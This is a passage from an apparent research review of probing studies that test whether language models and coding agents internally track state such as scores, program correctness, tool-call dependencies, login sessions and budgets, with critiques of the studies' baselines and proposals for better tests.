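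| Event | Leo | James | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 18 | 15 | 48 |
| Carol gives 2 points to Leo | 17 | 18 | 13 | 48 |
| Leo loses 2 points | 15 | 18 | 13 | 46 |
| Leo loses 3 points | 12 | 18 | 13 | 43 |

The transfer conserves the total number of points, while the losses reduce it. But the question is about Leo's score, which is neither conserved nor a total over the three people. A model can therefore answer it while ignoring James, Carol's remaining points and the total.

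Across 18 models, accuracy was 84.9 percent on single arithmetic steps but 31.7 percent after three to seven events, when the models had to reply with just a number. Accuracy fell from 52.4 percent when one event affected the person in question to 18.2 percent when four or more did. With 50 or more events, no model was right more than 10 percent of the time. Asking the models to write out their steps, and giving them room to do so, raised accuracy on the short problems to 88.0 percent.

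The low scores are partly due to the format, which limited replies to 16 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of tokens on all 60 short problems and scored zero, but it solved all 60 when it had space to write out its steps. Llama-3.3-70B ran out only once. It solved 31 with the limit and all 60 when it wrote out its steps, so truncated replies don't fully explain the difference.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether models can report a score that never changed. They kept the list of events the same length but redirected the events that had affected the people in question to others, so a model could answer by copying the starting scores. When the question covered four people, accuracy averaged 51.7 percent, compared with 23.3 percent when the scores had changed. GPT-5.2 made no errors in either version, while Llama-3.3-70B got 19 of 20 unchanged sets of scores right and none of the changed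 ones. A model that can copy scores but cannot reliably update them would be expected to show such a gap. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that final answers cannot show whether a model maintains the scores or recomputes them when asked.

The same prompts would test a total more directly if the question were how many points everyone has combined. A model could then answer 43 by subtracting the two losses from 48, without working out anyone's score. An answer of 48 would suggest that the model had copied the opening total, and an answer of 41 would suggest that it had counted Carol's gift as a loss.

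## Environment state in agents working through many steps

An agent's log is less complete than a prompt about points won and lost, which lists every event that matters. A coding agent can see what it typed into a file, but the log often has no explicit record of whether the program now works. The agent also writes much of the log itself, including plans and notes that may be wrong.

Three studies from 2026 fitted linear probes to hidden states from logs of this kind to predict the condition of a program, the links between an agent's tool calls, and the status of a login session. None of these is a conserved quantity, but a probe for an agent's remaining budget or stock would have the same problems.

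### Whether the program works

In the largest study, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, two open models worked on 1,231 real software tasks, up to ten times each. This gave 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it failed any test that had originally passed. They recorded the hidden state at every fifth token the model generated and labelled it with the results for the latest edit. Linear probes reached these AUCs at their best layers:

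| Property | Laguna-XS.2, SWE-Bench-Verified | Laguna-XS.2, SWE-Bench-Pro | Qwen3.6-35B, SWE-Bench-Verified | Qwen3.6-35B, SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The researchers conclude that the models maintain a representation of the program and update it as they edit. Probes that predict whether the program passes its tests scored 0.65 to 0.78 on the benchmark they had not trained on, so they did not depend on one set of tasks. The evidence from probes that predict whether the program parses is weaker. On SWE-Bench-Pro, these probes did almost as well at the first layer as at the best one, and they fell to roughly chance on the other benchmark. SWE-Bench-Pro covers several programming languages,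 and the probes may have learned which languages or repositories often fail to compile.

The only baseline was a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored 0.50 to 0.51 but can't rule out surface cues.

One such cue is whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before the first edit, the agent cannot have reduced the number of failing tests or broken a passing one, and the program normally fails the benchmark's tests because the bug is still there. Suppose half of the hidden states come from before the first edit, and the program is correct in 60 percent of the later ones. All the correct cases then come after the first edit, and five sevenths of the incorrect cases come before it. A probe that detects only whether an edit has happened would have an AUC of 0.86.

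A probe may also predict correctness from how hard the task looks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probed a small Qwen3 model at the last token of 444 programming problems, before the model had written any code for its hidden states to represent. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881, or 0.842 after correcting for prompt length. Splitting the data by task, as the coding-agent study did, prevents a probe from relying on memorised tasks, but it can still use signs of difficulty that tasks share.

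*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reuses the runs on SWE-Bench-Verified. In 59 percent of tasks for Laguna and 65 percent for Qwen, every attempt had the same outcome. Linear probes for the final outcome, fitted to hidden states from the first ten turns, had an average AUC of only 0.513 and 0.509 at comparing runs of the same task. The hidden states did encode a run's length, with an R squared of up to 0.98, and its repository, with an AUC of up to 1.00. The claim about the current program could still hold, because these probes predicted the final outcome and many agents may not have edited anything by turn ten. But these results mean that the scores for the current program need the same comparison within tasks.

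Cues such as transcript length and text similarity don't explain everything that researchers decode from agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that internal states worked better than either cue for detecting failed runs on its agent benchmark.

The log itself may also contain the answer. Agents run tests as they work, and a model's hidden states will reflect a test report it has just read. A classifier given the latest test output would show how much this contributes to the probe's accuracy, although the tests an agent runs may not be the ones that determine the label.

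The researchers acknowledge that their probes do not show that the agents use the decoded properties. They also note that hidden states contain information about the task and the conversation, and they rely on the probes to separate this from information about the program. They do not test whether the stage of the run, the task's difficulty or the test output could explain the scores. A direct test would compare hidden states from the same run just before and after an edit that changes the label, using a baseline given the number of edits and the latest test output.

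### Predicting edits 25 steps ahead

The same study trained probes to predict the label some number of steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the program passes the tests fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on SWE-Bench-Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-Bench-Pro. At 50 steps, it was still about 0.52 and 0.60. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents anticipate programs they have not yet written.

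Labels change only at edits, however, and the median run had two edits, so the label 25 steps ahead is often the same as the current one. If 80% of the future labels of each kind match the current label, a probe that detects only the current label predicts the future one with an AUC of 0.8, well above the scores the study found. Task difficulty could explain why the scores level off above chance, since it stays the same throughout a run. To show anticipation, the probes would have to predict the label correctly when an upcoming edit changes it, and beat a baseline that uses only the current label.

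### Links between tool calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, used a much stronger set of baselines. Qwen3-32B served customers of a simulated shop by calling tools, for example to look up a user and then fetch that user's order. Sun and Kazakov counted a call as dependent on an earlier one if its arguments repeated at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's output. Of 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, 286 were dependent. The probe received the hidden states just after each call in a pair, averaged over seven layers. For each run, they trained a probe on the other runs and tested it on that one.

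| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Positions of the two calls | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Positions and an untrained network's hidden states | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B's hidden states | 0.869 |

The untrained network did worse than positions alone, probably because thousands of uninformative inputs made the probe overfit. The positions-only score of 0.830 is therefore the more useful baseline, but it is still weak, because the labels are defined by a four-character rule on the text and a program that applied the rule would score 1. The probe also reads the hidden state after the later call, when the copied characters are already in the log. The result is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the links, but it doesn't show that the agent planned them.

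Counting only exact ID matches gave a clearer result, with an AUC of 0.947 for the hidden states and 0.658 for positions. However, it is unclear how many links this result is based on, because the appendix gives 312 under the stricter rule and 414 under the original one, while the main text gives 286.

Sun and Kazakov argue that the probe responds to the structure of the calls and not to the values passed between them. They swapped an ID in a tool's output for another, or replaced the output with an empty result, and let the agent continue. They report effect sizes of 0.06 for the swapped ID and 0.87 for the empty result, but the first is the change in how far the decoded links were from the correct ones, while the second is the difference between the links decoded before and after the change. Measured the same way as the swap, the empty result had an effect of 0.00. Only 32 of the 120 swaps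 affected a value that a later call would need.

A repeat on another benchmark kept the later calls fixed and produced effects of 0.02 and 0.70. But in this setup, swapping an ID that a later call reuses breaks the link under the study's own definition. A probe that doesn't react to the swap may have learned only which tools usually supply which others.

To test whether the links affect behaviour, Sun and Kazakov took 80 pairs of runs that differed in one link and replaced the hidden state at the earlier call with the hidden state from the other run. At layer 57 of 64, this moved the probe's reading at the later, unedited call toward the other run's link in 87.5 percent of pairs, but only by 0.008 on average. At layer 41, the reading moved slightly away from that link. The agent's next tool call never changed. They therefore claim only that the information spreads through the network, which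 is all the evidence supports.

### A login session and counting to three

In an informal experiment from August 2026, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B read about 4,000 artificial records of login sessions. Users can write only while logged in. Three failed login attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the number of failures to zero. A session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, in breach of the rules, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. The records contain no label for the state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two.

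On new sessions, a linear probe identified the state 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for a classifier that used only the text and 20 percent for always guessing the most common state. The results are more informative for cases where the same events in another order would lead to a different state, such as a login and a logout. The probe identified the state in 80.8 percent of these cases, while any method that ignores order can reach at most 60.4 percent.

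The hidden states therefore reflect the order of events, which is better evidence of tracking than the other two studies provide. Much of this order information may come from the latest login or logout, since each overrides what came before. A baseline given only the most recent event of each kind would measure how much.

The probe failed where the model had to count. In the cases where order matters, it distinguished two failures from a locked account only 50.8 percent of the time, and 56 percent in a second set of sessions that stated the rules. Its accuracy at recognising two failures fell from 82 percent right after the second failure to 10 percent after five to eight uneventful turns, when it usually predicted "locked". The write-up suggests that the model becomes more certain that the account is locked. But little can happen after an account is locked, so the probe may have learned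 to associate long uneventful stretches with locked accounts.

### Is the model wrong, or the probe?

If the probe predicts "locked" after two failures, the model may have miscounted and the probe may be reading that mistake correctly, or the model may have kept no count and the probe may be guessing. The login experiment used a split-half test to distinguish these cases. It trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their predictions in cases where the original probe was wrong. If the hidden state encodes a wrong count, both new probes should find it and agree. They agreed in only 34 percent of these cases. For any pair of states that the original probe confused, they agreed at most 62 percent of the time. The write-up concludes that the model keeps no count and that the probes were guessing.

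Low agreement doesn't establish this, because the model may encode the count nonlinearly or at a different token. In either case, linear probes at the tested token would also perform at chance. Each new probe also had only half the training data, so it could have missed a weak signal. With two possible states, two probes with random outputs would match 50 percent of the time and both be wrong 25 percent of the time. The 34 percent result is therefore below chance if agreement means giving the same answer, but above chance if it means giving the same wrong answer.

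High agreement would also be ambiguous, because probes trained on similar sessions can learn the same shortcut. If both had learned to associate quiet stretches with locked accounts, they would agree on a wrong answer, and the test would wrongly attribute the error to the model.

The test would need a correction for a numerical target such as total stock, because a least-squares probe with no useful information predicts the average total, and two such probes agree almost perfectly. Researchers would have to allow for this pull toward the average, then check whether the probes make the same errors in particular episodes. For example, if both predict 20.5 when the true total is 19, the hidden state may reflect a loss calculated from the opening stock.

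### How the three designs compare

| | *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* | Sun and Kazakov | Login sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Four properties of the current program | Whether a call reuses an earlier call's output | One of six session states |
| Split | By task | By run | By session |
| Baselines | Shuffled labels | Random labels, position, tool names, text overlap, untrained network | Text only, order-blind limit, random labels, untrained network |
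| Intervention | None | Replaced hidden states, which left the agent's action unchanged | None |
| Claim supported | Decodable, but only against shuffled labels | Decodable | Decodable, and partly tracked, except for the count of failures |

None of the three provides evidence that the agent or model uses what the probe decodes.

### Testing the state through actions

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, studies agents' actions and does not examine hidden states. The prompt includes a piece of information, such as a reason, a memory or a veto, that should determine which of six actions the agent takes. Jia changes this information and checks whether the action changes accordingly, then changes irrelevant details and checks whether the action stays the same. Qwen2.5-32B chose the correct action 99.8 percent of the time with the deciding information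 and 3.7 percent of the time without it.

In a further test, two other models received only the deciding information and always chose the correct action. That information included the correct action's code, so the test mostly measured whether the models follow instructions. When the information came from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini still acted on it 95.8 percent of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3 percent.

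Jia uses "causal" to mean the effect of changing the prompt, and makes no claim about mechanisms inside the model. The method can show that an action depends on information given in the prompt, but a warehouse agent would have to work out its total stock rather than read it there.

Researchers can adapt the test by making the right action depend on a total that the log doesn't print. Suppose the warehouses open with 24 units and damp reduces the total to 19, as in the earlier example. A customer then orders 20 units, which may come from any warehouse. An agent that has the current total will decline the order, while one that relies on the opening total will accept it. To show that the agent tracks the total, a probe must decode the current total before the order arrives. If the agent uses the decoded total, raising it from 19 to 24 at that point should make the agent accept.

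An agent's mistakes can also link a probe's output to its behaviour, without any edits to its hidden states. Arghal and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to decode a map from the hidden states of their grid-walking agent, then compared the agent's moves with that map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded one. An agent acting on a mistaken map would behave this way, but in open grids two of the four directions are often correct, so many wrong moves would fit an inaccurate decoded map by chance. In mazes, where usually only one direction is correct, the figure was 37.4 percent. For the warehouses, similar evidence would be agents accepting the order for 20 units mainly in episodes where the probe wrongly reads 20 or more.

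### What a probe for a budget would need

Agents already work with conserved quantities. The coding agents had a limit of 100 steps per run, so the steps used and the steps left always added up to 100. A probe for the steps left would probably be very accurate, because hidden states encode a run's length, but it might be detecting only the position in the log.

Monetary budgets have a similar problem if the prompt displays them. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks with limits on cost, time and storage. At each turn, they asked the agent to predict a range for the cost still to come. Ranges from the best of five models contained the true figure about half of the time. But the prompt included a summary of what the agent had used so far, so the amount left under a known limit could be found by subtraction. *R³-Bench* (2026) shows the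 agent both how many actions it has used and how many remain. These are reasonable ways to study planning, but a probe could recover the remaining budget from the displayed numbers.

To use the coding-agent design for a budget, researchers would need actions that use up different amounts of it and a log that doesn't show the running total. They would update the label after every step and compare probe and baseline scores within runs, with the baseline given the step number and the count of each kind of action.

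In the tool-call design, the probe's output should now depend on the values in the calls. If a transfer from A to B rises from 3 to 5 units, the decoded stock levels of A and B should change and the decoded total should stay the same. If a delivery rises from 3 to 5 units, the decoded total should rise by 2. A probe that passes both tests on unseen episodes responds to the number's role as well as its size.

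The login design's test for order would need events such as the damp, because ordinary transfers lead to the same stock in any order.

All three designs should also test the probe on logs with different names and timing. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B had a balanced accuracy of 0.958 on questions about a record of interventions. Accuracy fell to 0.847 when the names changed, and to 0.583, not far above chance (0.5), when the delays between cause and effect changed.

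### Notes and written reasoning

An agent can write down "19 units left" and copy that number in later steps. The agent and its notes together then keep track of the stock, even if the hidden states never update the count between notes. As with printed stock counts, researchers should score a probe separately on steps where the total has changed since the last note.

Incorrect notes make a better test. Suppose the damp has reduced the total to 19 units, and a researcher then inserts a note giving the total as 24. A probe reading of 24 would suggest that the hidden state follows the note, while a reading of 19 would suggest that it follows the events. The order for 20 units would then test whether the agent acts on the note or the events.

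*Claim Laundering* (2026) provides some evidence that hidden states can contain more than the written record. It fitted linear probes to predict whether an agent's last step had taken effect. Across the phone tasks, the probes reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the text. In two other environments the probes reached 1.00, but according to the paper, obvious textual cues may explain those scores, so they should not be taken as evidence of sophisticated reasoning.

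A probe is also more likely to find the state at some points in the agent's written reasoning than at others. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, the nonlinear probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75 percent before the agent reasoned to 60 percent afterwards, while a separate decoder for the agent's next move improved from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. A probe placed just before an action could therefore miss a total that the agent had used earlier in its reasoning. The linear probe reached only 39.1 percent before reasoning on grids of 11 by 11 squares, compared with 75.7 percent for the nonlinear probe.

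A model's hidden states during reasoning can contain usable information about the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied such states into runs where the model had to answer directly. On average, 17 percent of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent from Qwen 2.5 7B recovered the answer. Researchers should therefore test a probe for total stock before, during and after the reasoning, although only success before it would show that the model had been tracking the total.
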